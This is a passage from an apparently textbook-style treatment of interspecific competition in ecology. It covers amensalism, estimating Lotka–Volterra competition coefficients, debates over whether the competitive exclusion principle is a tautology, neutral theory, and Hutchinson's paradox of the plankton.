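Competition is strongly asymmetric when one population slows the other much more than it is slowed in return. The extreme case is amensalism, in which one population is harmed and the other is unaffected. If population 2 has no effect on population 1, α₁₂ is zero and population 1 follows the logistic equation, so it grows to K₁ whatever population 2 does. It then crowds population 2 as much as α₂₁K₁ of population 2's own members would. This leaves room for

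K₂ − α₂₁K₁

members of population 2. With capacities of 1,000 and 800, 200 survive if α₂₁ is 0.6, and none if it is 0.8 or more. The whole outcome for population 2 depends on whether α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂.

A small positive α₁₂ changes little. If α₁₂ is 0.05, population 2 at its carrying capacity of 800 slows population 1's growth only as much as 40 members of population 1 would. Population 1 has a carrying capacity of 1,000, so it can always grow when rare. Founder control is therefore impossible, and starting with larger numbers cannot prevent population 2 from being excluded. As before, population 2 survives only if α₂₁K₁ is below K₂.

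Population 2 can also die out because population 1 becomes larger, even if each member of population 1 does no more harm than before. If α₂₁ stays at 0.6 and K₁ rises from 1,000 to 1,400, population 1 at its capacity crowds population 2 as much as 840 members of population 2 would, which is more than population 2's capacity of 800.

Amensalism also makes the usual measure of niche overlap, the square root of α₁₂α₂₁, misleading. If α₁₂ is 0.01 and α₂₁ is 0.9, the overlap is only 0.095, so the populations seem hardly to compete. Population 2 still dies out, because the difference in fitness is too large for coexistence even at this low overlap.

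### Exclusion without benefit

When α₁₂ is zero, population 1 gains nothing from the loss of population 2 and has 1,000 members both before and after it. Population 1 can still drive population 2 extinct, because population 2's growth depends on the harm it suffers, and the equations have no term for whether population 1 benefits from that harm.

A herd of cattle may trample the eggs of a ground-nesting bird. The bird takes none of the cattle's grass, so the herd would be no larger without the bird. The birds will still die out if trampling destroys their eggs faster than they can replace them. The harm can be a by-product of feeding, moving or producing waste, such as the alcohol in Gause's yeast cultures. A species may also exclude another by carrying a disease that it tolerates better, as grey squirrels do in Britain.

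In the original predator–prey equations, predators decline when their prey becomes scarce, which gives the remaining prey a chance to recover. With amensalism, population 2 gets no such chance because population 1 stays at its full size while population 2 dies out.

### How common is competition in nature?

By the early 1980s, ecologists had done enough field experiments to count how often competition occurred. Two 1983 reviews, one by Thomas Schoener and the other by Connell (1983), *On the Prevalence and Relative Importance of Interspecific Competition*, both found it frequently. Goldberg and Barton (1992), in *Patterns and Consequences of Interspecific Competition in Natural Communities*, report that Schoener found at least some significant harm from competitors in 92% of studies of land plants.

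Goldberg and Barton found 101 plant experiments in seven journals from 1979 to 1988. Most removed neighbouring plants and recorded how the remaining plants did. Neighbours caused some significant harm in 83% of the 71 experiments that tested their effect on individual plants, but in only 61% of the 18 that tested their effect on whole populations. In a third of those 18, neighbours had some significant benefit. The 61% figure is more relevant to the equations, which describe populations.

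These percentages probably overstate how common competition is. An experiment counted as showing competition if it found "at least some" harm, so experiments with more comparisons were more likely to count. If neighbours had no effect, an experiment with ten independent comparisons, each a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, would find harm in at least one of them about 22% of the time. Ecologists also tend to test species that they expect to compete, and results showing no effect may be harder to publish.

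The experiments were also short. Goldberg and Barton found that 62% lasted a year or less, and none of those measuring populations lasted more than three years. Experiments this short can show that neighbours slow a plant's growth, but usually not that they would exclude it. It was also often unclear how neighbours caused the harm, since removing them can help a plant by driving away a herbivore that eats both the plant and its neighbours.

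Goldberg and Barton mainly criticized the earlier reviews for concentrating on whether competition occurs. In their own sample, 63% of the experiments tested only whether competition harmed a single species at one time and place. Such experiments cannot show whether competition is asymmetric, because they do not measure that species' effect on its competitors.

In a 1981 tally of competition between insects in natural conditions, amensalism and near amensalism, in which one species is harmed and the other is affected little or not at all, were at least twice as common as more equal competition. This contradicted the common assumption that each competitor substantially harms the other.

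Missed effects could inflate that ratio. Suppose the two species in every pair harm each other equally, and an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting each effect. It will detect both effects a quarter of the time and only one of them half the time, so one-sided results will outnumber two-sided ones by two to one. Missed effects cannot explain cases where ecologists detected both effects and found one much weaker, but they could explain many apparent cases of pure amensalism. To distinguish real amensalism from a missed effect, an experimenter would need to remove each species in turn and report how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

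## Measuring competition coefficients

If a plant grows faster after its neighbours are gone, competition was slowing it. But to predict which species will persist, an ecologist needs values for K₁, K₂, α₁₂ and α₂₁ that are precise enough to show whether each species can grow when rare.

### A small regression

Dividing population 2's growth equation by N₂ gives its growth per individual:

r₂ − (r₂/K₂)N₂ − (r₂α₂₁/K₂)N₁.

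On a graph with N₁ and N₂ as the two horizontal axes, this is a flat, tilted surface, which is fixed by its height and two slopes. An ecologist can estimate all three by setting up plots with different numbers of each species, measuring growth, and fitting the surface by least squares. Imagine nine plots in which population 2 grows at these rates per individual per year:

| | N₁ = 0 | N₁ = 400 | N₁ = 800 |
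|---|---|---|---|
| N₂ = 100 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| N₂ = 500 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| N₂ = 900 | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Because the population sizes are evenly spaced, the slopes depend only on the outer rows and columns. Average growth falls from 0.15 in the first column to −0.15 in the last, so each member of population 1 lowers growth by 0.30/800 = 0.000375. Average growth falls by 0.40 from the top row to the bottom, so each member of population 2 lowers it by 0.0005. Across the nine plots, growth averages zero and the populations average 400 and 500, so r₂ is 400 × 0.000375 + 500 × 0.0005 = 0.40. K₂ is 0.40/0.0005 = 800, and α₂₁ is 0.000375/0.0005 = 0.75.

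If K₁ is 1,000, population 1 at its carrying capacity limits population 2's growth as much as 750 members of population 2 would. That is below K₂, which is 800, so population 2 should grow when rare. With an α₁₂ of 0.5, the two species would coexist at 960 and 80 individuals, respectively.

The fitted surface accounts for almost 99% of the variation in growth, but it does not establish whether population 2 would recover when rare. The plots scatter around the surface with a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives α₂₁ a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.96. Population 2's estimated growth rate when rare is 0.025, and the errors in α₂₁ and K₂ together give it an interval from −0.038 to 0.088. The data are therefore consistent with a population that grows by 9% a year or one that declines by 4% a year. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about 40 plots.

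### What each design can identify

*Response Surface Experimental Designs for Investigating Interspecific Competition* (Inouye 2001) compares three ways of choosing the plots. The table shows a response-surface design, which varies the numbers of both species independently. An additive design fixes the number of one species and varies the other, as in the middle row. That row shows how much population 1 harms population 2, but not how much population 2 harms itself, so α₂₁ cannot be calculated from it.

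A replacement series keeps the total number of individuals constant and swaps one species for the other. The diagonal from the bottom left of the table to the top right is such a series, with 900 individuals in every plot. Population 2's growth along this diagonal is −0.04, 0.03 and 0.06, so it rises by 0.000125 for each member of population 2 replaced by a member of population 1. That rise equals the difference between the two slopes, 0.0005 and 0.000375. Any other pair of slopes with the same difference would fit the series equally well once r₂ is adjusted.

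The choice of parameter values can reverse the prediction. An r₂ of 0.175, a K₂ of 700 and an α₂₁ of 0.5 fit the diagonal's trend, and they predict that population 2 can invade because α₂₁K₁ (500) is below K₂. An r₂ of 0.85, a K₂ of 850 and an α₂₁ of 0.875 fit equally well, but they predict that population 2 dies out because α₂₁K₁ (875) is above K₂. More plots along the same diagonal would not distinguish between these fits, but a second series with a different total would.

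The range of densities also affects the accuracy of the estimates. Inouye simulated 500 experiments for each of six response-surface designs, using a true competition coefficient of 1.5. When the data were noisy, the design with only low densities gave estimates averaging 2.70, with a standard deviation of 3.3. A full grid extending well above the carrying capacity gave an average of 1.53, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A set of replacement series at several total densities did about as well as the grid for the same number of individuals.

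Few ecologists were using response surface designs to estimate competition coefficients. Inouye found 43 competition experiments in the journal *Ecology* from 1994 to 1999. Ten used a response surface, and only one of those fitted an explicit competition model to the results.

### Removing and adding competitors in the field

Ecologists can rarely set up a full grid of density combinations in the wild, so they usually disturb the populations already there. In 1984 Edward Bender, Ted Case and Michael Gilpin distinguished two kinds of disturbance. In a press experiment, the ecologist changes one population, holds it at the new level, and waits for the others to settle. In a pulse experiment, the ecologist changes one population once and measures how the others' growth initially responds.

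In the earlier coexistence example, population 1 has 857 members and population 2 has 286. If an ecologist removes population 1 permanently, population 2 rises to its carrying capacity of 800. Dividing its gain of 514 members by the 857 removed gives α₂₁, which is 0.6. But if r₂ is 0.1 a year, the rise takes decades. A third species may also multiply once population 1 is gone, and its harm to population 2 is then included in the measured effect.

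A pulse avoids much of this confusion because the other species have had little time to respond. Removing 400 members of population 1 immediately raises population 2's annual growth rate by three percentage points. An ecologist would struggle to detect such a small change in one season, and if they wait longer, population 1 starts to recover. In theory the delay between the removal and the measurement is infinitely short, but in experiments it can be substantial. *Unraveling the temporal dependence of ecological interaction measures* (2025) examines how this delay affects the measured strength of an interaction. In *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*, Terry, Tabi and colleagues (2025) consider it essentially impossible to observe the small, brief disturbances that the theory assumes.

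### Vandermeer's four protozoa

In the laboratory, ecologists can also fit whole growth curves, as Gause did with his yeasts. In *The Competitive Structure of Communities*, Vandermeer (1969) applied Gause's method to *Paramecium aurelia*, *P. caudatum*, *P. bursaria* and a species of *Blepharisma*. He wanted to know whether coefficients from pairs of species would predict what happened when all four lived together.

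He grew each species alone, in every possible pair, and in the full mixture, using tubes of five millilitres. Every day he shook the tubes, took out a tenth of the liquid to count the animals, and replaced it with fresh medium containing bacteria. He estimated r and K from the species grown alone. For each pair he then drew a smooth curve through the counts by eye and calculated both coefficients at 31 different times. The estimates varied so much that he used their average only as a first guess, which he then adjusted by trial and error until the calculated curves resembled the data.

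The table gives his final values. Each row shows the effects on one species.

| Species affected | K | By *P. aurelia* | By *P. caudatum* | By *P. bursaria* | By *Blepharisma* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P. aurelia* | 671 | 1 | 1.75 | −2.00 | −0.65 |
| *P. caudatum* | 366 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| *P. bursaria* | 230 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Blepharisma* | 194 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 1 |

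Three of the coefficients are negative, although all four species lived in the same bacterial medium. Adding one *P. bursaria* helped *P. aurelia* as much as removing two *P. aurelia* would have. *P. aurelia* nevertheless harmed *P. bursaria* enough to exclude it, since 0.50 × 671 is 336, above *P. bursaria*'s capacity of 230. (Vandermeer kept the cultures in the dark, so *P. bursaria* got no effective help from its algae.)

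Vandermeer used the coefficients to predict that in the mixture of all four species *P. bursaria* would die out, *Blepharisma* would become very scarce, and the other two would remain more numerous. That is what happened, and he found that the predicted order of abundance was right at almost every point in time. The predicted numbers were less accurate. His mean squared errors imply that a typical count differed from the prediction by a factor of about two, compared with 1.6 for the curves fitted to the pairs. *Blepharisma* was always more common than predicted.

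This was a stronger test than fitting curves to the mixture, because the predictions came from separate experiments. The result also went against Vandermeer's expectations. He believed that a third species often changes how two others interact, an effect called a higher-order interaction. He chose simple animals from different places because finding the effect even among them would suggest it was universal. He found almost none, which showed only that the effect was unimportant in this community.

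The predicted survival of *P. aurelia* is sensitive to small errors in the competition coefficient. A full population of *P. caudatum* crowds *P. aurelia* as much as 1.75 × 366 = 640 of its own members would. This is just below its carrying capacity of 671, so the equations predict about 64 *P. aurelia* alongside 347 *P. caudatum*. If the true coefficient were 5% higher, *P. caudatum* would exclude *P. aurelia*, the reverse of Gause's result. Vandermeer gave no margins of error, but the estimates vary so much that a 5% error would be small.

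### Regression on time series

Ecologists can run the same regression on populations they only observe, using natural changes in numbers instead of chosen densities. But if the two populations always rise and fall together, the data lie along a single line, and the regression cannot separate the effects of N₁ and N₂.

Counting errors cause a subtler problem by making coexistence look more likely than it is. If a steady population of 500 is counted as 550 one year and correctly the next, it seems to have shrunk because it was crowded. If it is undercounted the first year, it seems to have grown because it was sparse. These errors exaggerate how much a species limits its own growth, while random errors in counting its competitor tend to hide the competitor's effect.

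Microbiologists have much longer series. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) describes microbiome records with daily samples of dozens of types of microbe over several months. The typical size and pattern of the fluctuations match a model in which each type grows logistically in a randomly changing environment without affecting the others. Reproducing those patterns is therefore no evidence that a set of competition coefficients is correct. The paper also treats the true abundance as a hidden quantity, separate from its noisy measurement.

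Correlations between species are similarly unreliable. *Metriplectic Lotka–Volterra systems with noise* (2026) holds the interactions fixed in simulations and changes only the noise, which alone produces correlations between the populations. Some interactions do not affect the long-run distribution of population sizes but do affect the order of changes over time. The paper's method recovered every coefficient to within 0.036 from one simulated series, but the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes.

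Real interactions may not follow that model. *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight* (2026) simulates populations with higher-order interactions, fits the ordinary regression to them, and checks whether the fitted model reproduces the series. The title suggests that the model can fit well even though it omits those interactions. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026) uses a neural network to learn how the coefficients change over time as microbes adapt and their environment varies. Letting the coefficients change is more realistic, but it means estimating more from the same data.

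Another approach, which *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities* (2026) takes, is to estimate only the average and spread of the coefficients, together with the strength of environmental noise. These may be enough to predict whether a large community is stable, but they cannot show which of two particular species will exclude the other. Terry and colleagues note that methods assuming no particular model often need more than 35 to 40 observations, even for simplified communities.

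### Overlap in resource use

The overlap between two species' diets can be measured without experiments, but a model is needed to convert it into competition coefficients. In MacArthur's model, the two birds that ate seeds and insects in opposite proportions had coefficients of 0.6 each. If every bird of species 2 ate twice as much of both foods, its diet would have the same proportions, but α₁₂ would rise to 1.2 and α₂₁ would fall to 0.3.

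Two species can also eat exactly the same food without competing, if there is more of it than they can eat. Conversely, low overlap may result from strong competition. An observer who recorded only where Connell's adult barnacles lived would have concluded that the two species barely competed. Overlap in diet also does not measure the direct harm that species do to each other.

Terry and colleagues warn that coefficients calculated from overlap are sensitive to the form of the model and to how strongly each species is assumed to limit itself. Researchers very rarely check whether the resulting equations match how the populations change.

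### Competition within and between plant species

Theory predicts that coexisting species should limit themselves more than they limit each other. Reviews in the 1990s found little evidence of this in plants, but few of the experiments they covered had measured the quantities needed to test it. In *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, Adler, Smull and colleagues (2018) searched more than 5,400 publications and found only 39 with usable estimates of the competitive effect per plant, or per unit of plant cover or mass, both within and between species.

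From these they took 577 comparisons of a species' effect on itself with its effect on another. Both effects were harmful in 67% of them, and in those cases competition within species was on average four to five times as strong as competition between species. In most of the rest, plants harmed their own species and helped the other. For 136 pairs they could calculate the usual measure of niche overlap, the square root of α₁₂α₂₁, which averaged 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.42).

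An average this low is good evidence that many plant species differ enough to stabilise coexistence. It does not show that every pair can coexist, because stabilisation alone is not enough and in 23% of the pairs the overlap was not below 1.

The sample also probably exaggerates the difference, because ecologists mostly study common species and cannot measure pairs in which one species has already excluded the other. The overlap was higher in experiments, at 0.37, than in studies that only observed plants, where counting errors can inflate competition within species. Experiments are also biased, because small plots and short trials can leave out seasonal changes and soil diseases that help species coexist. In an experiment outside the sample, the average overlap for 97 pairs of Californian annual plants was 0.85.

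Adler and colleagues gave precise and imprecise estimates equal weight because many studies did not report their uncertainty. Kinlock (2019) later developed a method for combining plant experiments that accounts for uncertainty. Tuck and colleagues (2018) suspected that whatever makes the difference so large in undisturbed vegetation would also make the effects of removing a competitor harder to predict.

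Buche and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence*, reached a similar conclusion about niches from a wider range of organisms. Their result concerns coexistence predicted from coefficients, not observed coexistence. Models can also wrongly predict exclusion. Adler and colleagues cite models based on one-year experiments that predicted exclusion for many pairs of plants that appear to coexist at the same site.

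### Measuring growth when rare

The coefficients matter mainly for predicting whether each species can grow when rare. An experimenter can test this directly by adding a few individuals of each species to a full population of the other. The test works even if competition is not linear, and it includes every effect the resident has on the newcomer.

Measuring growth when rare directly can also be more precise. In the regression above, the estimate of population 2's growth when rare had a standard error of 0.026 from nine plots, because the ecologist had to extend the fitted surface beyond the densities in the table. If all nine plots instead held population 1 at its carrying capacity and a few members of population 2, and growth varied between plots with the same standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error would be 0.03/3 = 0.010. The confidence interval around an average of 0.025 would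 then just exclude zero.

Small populations usually vary more than that. If ten newcomers each have an even chance of producing one offspring and an even chance of dying in a year, chance alone makes their growth rate vary with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The experimenter therefore needs many plots, or a resident population so large that even hundreds of newcomers are rare by comparison. Newcomers that are all young adults may also multiply at first and decline later, and an Allee effect can make the result misleading. The test does not give equilibrium sizes or explain the result. To predict what would happen if the climate or food supply changed, an ecologist still has to estimate the coefficients or study the resources.

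## Is the competitive exclusion principle a law or a tautology?

The competitive exclusion principle is meant to apply to all species, whereas a measured competition coefficient applies to one pair of species in one place, so the principle's exact wording matters. Ecologists have used three versions of it.

The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960). He considered all four words ambiguous and chose them to remind readers that the limits of the principle were still unclear. A second version is that no two species can occupy the same niche. The third, which theorists developed in the 1960s, is that the number of species coexisting at constant population sizes cannot exceed the number of resources that limit them.

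Hardin also gave a longer statement of the principle. If two populations do not interbreed, live in the same place and have the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other. He called this the weak form. The strong form drops the condition about speed, because according to his "axiom of inequality" no two things in the real world are exactly equal.

Hardin illustrated the argument with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. If they start with equal sums, the favoured depositor will have twice as much as the other after about 7,100 years, and 99% of the money after about 47,000. Hardin was thinking of geological time, so this slowness did not trouble him. A bigger limitation is that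 the interest rates never depend on the balances, so the example leaves out species that can escape exclusion by growing faster when they become rare.

### Who stated the principle first?

In 1904 Joseph Grinnell wrote that two species with approximately the same food habits were unlikely to stay evenly balanced in the same region: "One will crowd out the other." This was a naturalist's generalisation, which Volterra proved in 1926 for the case of a single shared food. Hardin found several passages in Darwin's *Origin of Species* that come close to the principle, and he suspected that it might have originated in economics. In 1883 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had argued that if two merchants sell identical goods, whichever lowers his price will take all the customers.

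The name "Gause's principle" came from English ecologists, above all David Lack, who studied the finches of the Galápagos Islands. Lack had once thought that the differences between the birds' beaks did not particularly matter for what they ate. After reading Gause, he reasoned that two species with the same needs would almost never be equally well adapted, so one should eliminate the other. Since three species of ground finch lived together on the same islands, he inferred that something had to be keeping them from competing. In March 1944 the British Ecological Society held a symposium on the subject. Lack and Charles Elton defended what the meeting's report called "Gause's contention", while Captain Diver attacked it with examples of similar plants and animals that apparently lived and fed together.

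Hardin thought it was a mistake to name the principle after Gause. Gause had credited Lotka and Volterra with the theory, and Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart had argued that Gause made no statement resembling the later principle. Their claim is slightly overstated, because Gause did write that two competitors would both persist only if each had a niche where it had the advantage. But he did not use the later wording or compare the number of species with the number of resources.

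### Why only one species survives on one resource

Volterra's argument about total food consumption can be restated in terms of the amount of the resource that is still available, R. Let each population have a break-even level, R₁* or R₂*, at which it neither grows nor shrinks. If growth per individual rises in a straight line with R, then

(dN₁/dt)/N₁ = γ₁(R − R₁*),
(dN₂/dt)/N₂ = γ₂(R − R₂*),

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how strongly each population responds to the resource. Dividing each equation by its γ and subtracting the second from the first cancels R and leaves the constant R₂* − R₁*. As in Volterra's version, a weighted ratio of the two populations therefore grows or shrinks exponentially unless their break-even levels are equal, and the population with the lower level excludes the other.

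Suppose γ₁ is 0.01 and R₁* is 20 units of food, while γ₂ is 0.02 and R₂* is 25. At 100 units, species 2 grows at a rate of 1.5 a year and species 1 at only 0.8. Species 2 grows faster until food falls to 30 units. But species 1 can reduce the food to 20 units, where species 2 shrinks by 10% a year. Hardin's condition that one population "multiplies" faster is therefore incomplete, because the winner can be the population that grows more slowly when food is plentiful. The American ecologist David Tilman generalised this result as the R* rule: the species that can persist at the lowest level of a shared resource outcompetes the others (Simha, 2022).

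Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, list the assumptions behind Volterra's model, some of which he never stated. As in the competition equations, populations have no age structure, conditions are constant and the same everywhere, and there are no delays. The model also assumes that the species affect each other only through the resource, that the resource is uniform in quality, and that growth per individual rises linearly with the amount of resource. Exclusion follows only if the species' break-even resource levels differ and the populations are large enough for chance not to matter.

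The straight-line assumption is false for real organisms, since none can grow infinitely fast on unlimited food. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, considered this a serious problem for any general proof, but they later showed that the one-resource case doesn't need the assumption. Their proof does require that the amount of free resource, R, depend only on the current population sizes, as it does for space. If R is below the lowest break-even level, every population shrinks and frees some of the resource. When R reaches that level, the best competitor holds steady while the others keep shrinking, so R rises above it and cannot fall back below. The best competitor then grows to its carrying capacity, and the others die out.

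Either assumption is enough to prove exclusion on one resource. If neither holds, for example because the resource is a prey population that takes time to regrow, two species can coexist on it while their numbers fluctuate. Species can also coexist when other assumptions fail. Armstrong and McGehee cite a 1972 model in which two predators share a single prey species by eating it at different stages of its life.

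### Counting species and resources

The third version extends the argument to several resources. A population stays constant only if the resources are at levels where its births and deaths balance. In the example above, constant numbers of both species would require the food to be at 20 and 25 units at once. With two resources, each species has a line of resource combinations at which its births and deaths balance. Two such lines can cross, but a third will pass through the same point only by coincidence.

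Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins called this coincidence "infinitely unlikely" in 1964. Armstrong and McGehee proved that even if it happens, the populations will not have a stable equilibrium. A slight change in the growth rates can move a stable equilibrium but cannot remove it. When there are fewer resources than species, however, an arbitrarily small change can always leave the species with no shared equilibrium, so any equilibrium they had before the change cannot have been stable.

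This version is a theorem. It covers resources and any other limiting factors, meaning anything that determines the species' growth rates and depends on their numbers. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the factors are the two crowding sums, N₁ + α₁₂N₂ and N₂ + α₂₁N₁. If α₁₂α₂₁ is 1, the second sum is a fixed multiple of the first, so there is only one factor and stable coexistence is impossible. Otherwise there are two factors, and the theorem allows stable coexistence but does not guarantee it.

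This generality makes the theorem hard to use in the field. If each species has its own specialised disease, for example, there is at least one limiting factor per species, and the theorem does not rule out their coexistence. An ecologist who observes ten species therefore cannot infer that there are ten foods. To predict that some of the species will disappear, the ecologist would first have to identify all the limiting factors.

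### Could any observation refute it?

Hardin himself described the problem. Suppose an ecologist puts together two species that seem to have the same niche. If one dies out, the ecologist declares the principle proved. If both persist, the ecologist decides that their niches must differ and looks for the difference. Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart had already warned of a "circular process".

If ecologists treat coexistence as evidence that two species occupy different niches, then "no two species in one niche" is a definition, and no coexisting pair could ever count as a counterexample. The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin argued in 1961 that the principle was a tautology and could serve only as a rule for investigating coexistence. In 1976, the ecologist Robert Peters argued more broadly that several supposed theories in ecology and evolution, including competitive exclusion, were tautologies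 and therefore predicted nothing.

Hardin defended the principle by arguing that scientists never test a law by itself. According to Newton's first law, a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. An observer who saw a body move in a curve would conclude that a force was acting on it rather than reject the law. Physicists test the law together with others, such as the law of gravitation, and Hardin thought that ecologists should likewise test the exclusion principle as part of a larger theory.

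The comparison works only if ecologists have an equivalent of the law of gravitation. Physicists can calculate the force on a planet from masses and distances before they know whether its path curves. An ecologist who starts from coexistence and searches for a difference will always find one, because any two species differ in something. The difference explains their coexistence only if it causes each species to limit itself more than it limits its rival. Experimenters can test that by removing the difference. In the modern experiment with *Paramecium bursaria*, the competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but without the algae one excluded the other.

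G. Evelyn Hutchinson accepted that the principle was "in a certain sense tautological" and thought this made it useful. If the theorem's premises hold, only one species survives on one resource, so an ecologist who finds two can be sure that at least one premise is false and can check them one by one. This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem is worthless, but real populations violate nearly all of the premises to some extent. It is therefore easier to find a violation than to show that it is large enough to prevent exclusion.

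### Evidence from the field

Other critics worried more about how ecologists used the principle. Lamont Cole replied to Hardin within four months in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), warning that such a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. He also objected that chance will eventually destroy every finite population, so if "coexist" means to live together forever, no two species can coexist, whatever their niches. Armstrong and McGehee accept this point and say their equations can show only strong tendencies toward coexistence.

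*Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) describes a possible counterexample from the harshest parts of the Arctic, where closely related plants with extremely similar requirements often grow together. Savile explained this by arguing that the physical environment frequently overrides competition. If cold and wind keep the plants too sparse to use up anything they share, the theorem does not apply to them, and they do not contradict the slogan either, because they are not really competitors. But an ecologist would have to check this, for example by planting them more densely and measuring whether they grow more slowly. Without such a check, concluding from the plants' coexistence that they must not be competing is as circular as concluding that their niches must differ.

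In the 1980s Piet den Boer, a Dutch ecologist who studied ground beetles, argued that closely related species live together more often than one would expect if they tended to exclude each other. He also tested whether coexisting beetles were active at different times of year, and concluded that competition did not explain the make-up of their communities. Loreau (1989) replied that these tests had so little statistical power that they would probably miss even the most extreme seasonal separation. A major cause was that den Boer had drawn his comparison species from the same communities he was testing. If competition had already shaped those communities, random selections from that pool would tend to show its effects too.

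Loreau's reply removes much of the evidence against competition in these beetles, but finding no separation with a weak test is not evidence for competition either. Den Boer's point about related species also remains a problem for the expectation that similar species live apart. Related species may prefer the same habitat for the same reasons, and this shared preference could bring them together more strongly than competition drives them apart.

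### Identical twins and neutral theory

Two species that were identical except that they did not interbreed would have the same zero-growth line, so in the competition equations they would keep whatever proportions they started with. Hardin's weak form does not apply, because neither species multiplies faster, and his strong form assumes that no such pair exists. The niche version fails, unless someone defines their niches as different because they both survive. The resource-counting theorem still holds, because it concerns stable coexistence and neither species recovers a lost share. Armstrong and McGehee count such a case as competitive exclusion, although neither species dies out in the equations.

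In 2001 the American ecologist Stephen Hubbell published a theory of communities made up of such equals. In his neutral theory, every individual has the same chance of dying and of reproducing, whatever its species. The simplest version has a fixed number of places, and when an individual dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen individual takes its place. The species' numbers drift until one species occupies every place. This takes about 690 average lifetimes if two species start with 500 individuals each, and about 690,000 if they start with 500,000 each, which is roughly 35 million years for trees that live for 50 years. Each species is equally likely to win, so competitive superiority doesn't determine the outcome. In the full theory, new species and immigrants replace those that are lost, and a diverse community can persist indefinitely even though no pair of species in it coexists stably.

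Hardin could reply that real species are never exactly equal. This is very likely true, but it is an empirical claim, and tiny differences do not always decide the winner. If one species reproduces 0.01% faster and each starts with 500 individuals, the faster species wins only about 51% of the time. With 500,000 each, it almost always wins, but only if its advantage lasts. A change in climate could reverse such a small advantage long before exclusion was complete.

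Carmel, Suprunenko and colleagues (2017), in *Using exclusion rate to unify niche and neutral perspectives on coexistence*, argue that ecologists should measure how fast exclusion happens, not only whether it happens. They separate similarity in resource preferences from similarity in competitive ability. If one species eats two foods at 90% of its rival's rates, for example, their preferences are identical but their abilities are not. In their model of two species and two resources, exclusion is faster when preferences are more alike and slower when abilities are more alike. Closely related species are probably similar in both respects. Carmel and colleagues calculated exclusion rates for 1,000 random pairs. The rates tended to be highest for moderately similar species and low for both very similar and very different ones. This contradicts the common expectation that the most similar species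 exclude each other fastest, although the result depends on the two kinds of similarity going together.

Neutral theory also makes one form of the principle testable, the empirical claim that real species coexist because their niches differ. If this is true, each species should increase when it is rare, whereas rare species in a neutral community have no such advantage. An experimenter could therefore refute the claim for a particular pair by showing that neither species tends to recover from low numbers. Adler and colleagues found low niche overlap in many pairs of plants, which is evidence against neutrality for those pairs. This does not rule out slow drift among more similar species, which could look the same as stable coexistence for thousands of years.

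## The paradox of the plankton and coexistence without equilibrium

A small volume of lake or sea water can contain tens of species of phytoplankton, drifting microscopic algae that live on light and dissolved nutrients. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species could live together in water that turbulence keeps mixed when they all need much the same materials, such as carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus. Enrichment experiments had shown that nutrients are very scarce in natural waters in summer, so competition should be severe. According to the exclusion principle, one species should displace the rest.

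Hutchinson looked for differences in niche but found too few to explain the coexistence of so many species. Light weakens with depth, but turbulence carries the algae up and down. Some species need vitamins that others release, and predators may limit some species, but he doubted that such relationships could explain how tens of species coexist. His main explanation was that conditions change before any species has time to exclude the others.

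### Exclusion time and the seasons

Hutchinson compared the time one species needs to displace another almost completely under constant conditions with the time a significant seasonal change takes. As a rough illustration, suppose two species start with equal numbers and one always grows faster per individual by an amount d. The ratio of their numbers then changes exponentially, and the slower species falls to 1% of the total after a time of about 4.6/d.

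| Organisms | Difference in growth rate (d) | Time to fall to 1% | What Hutchinson expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in a steady culture | 1 per day | 4.6 days | Exclusion before conditions change |
| Algae in a lake | 0.05 per day | 92 days | No equilibrium |
| Birds | 0.05 per year | 92 years | Exclusion over many seasons |

Competitive exclusion among the algae takes about one season, so the weather can change before it is complete. Birds live through many seasons and each species has to tolerate all of them, so seasonal changes are part of the conditions in which they compete. Hutchinson noted that the principle's main supporters had studied laboratory cultures or vertebrates, while its main critics had mostly studied field insects, which breed at intermediate speeds.

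### Delay or recovery?

Interrupting exclusion does not necessarily prevent it. Suppose species 1 has a per-capita growth rate advantage of 0.05 per day for 100 days, and then species 2 has the same advantage for 80 days. The ratio of species 2 to species 1 falls by a factor of 148 in the first period and rises by a factor of 55 in the second. After ten such cycles, or about five years, it has fallen by a factor of 22,000. Species 2 disappears even though the populations never reach an equilibrium. If both periods lasted 90 days, the ratio would return to its original value after every cycle, but a species that lost some of its share by accident would not regain it.

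Some of Hutchinson's own evidence suggests that delayed competitive exclusion is not enough to explain how plankton species coexist. In Linsley Pond, the remains of several kinds of diatom, algae with glassy shells, occur together in sediments that built up over centuries or millennia. He used this to argue that chance extinction was not important there. He also calculated that a species with a billion cells in a small lake would have a 1% chance of extinction from random births and deaths after about 220 million generations.

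A small but consistent disadvantage eliminates a species much faster. If algae divide every two days, a thousand years is about 180,000 generations. A species that begins with half the total will still have at least 1% after that long only if its average disadvantage is below about 0.003% per generation. Burson et al. (2019) list several studies that used unexplained variation in species' relative abundances to suggest that near-equal competitors coexist in phytoplankton. But unmeasured niche differences could also cause such variation. The thesis *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, which examines Hutchinson's solutions using two reservoirs, notes that niche differences still matter under disturbance.

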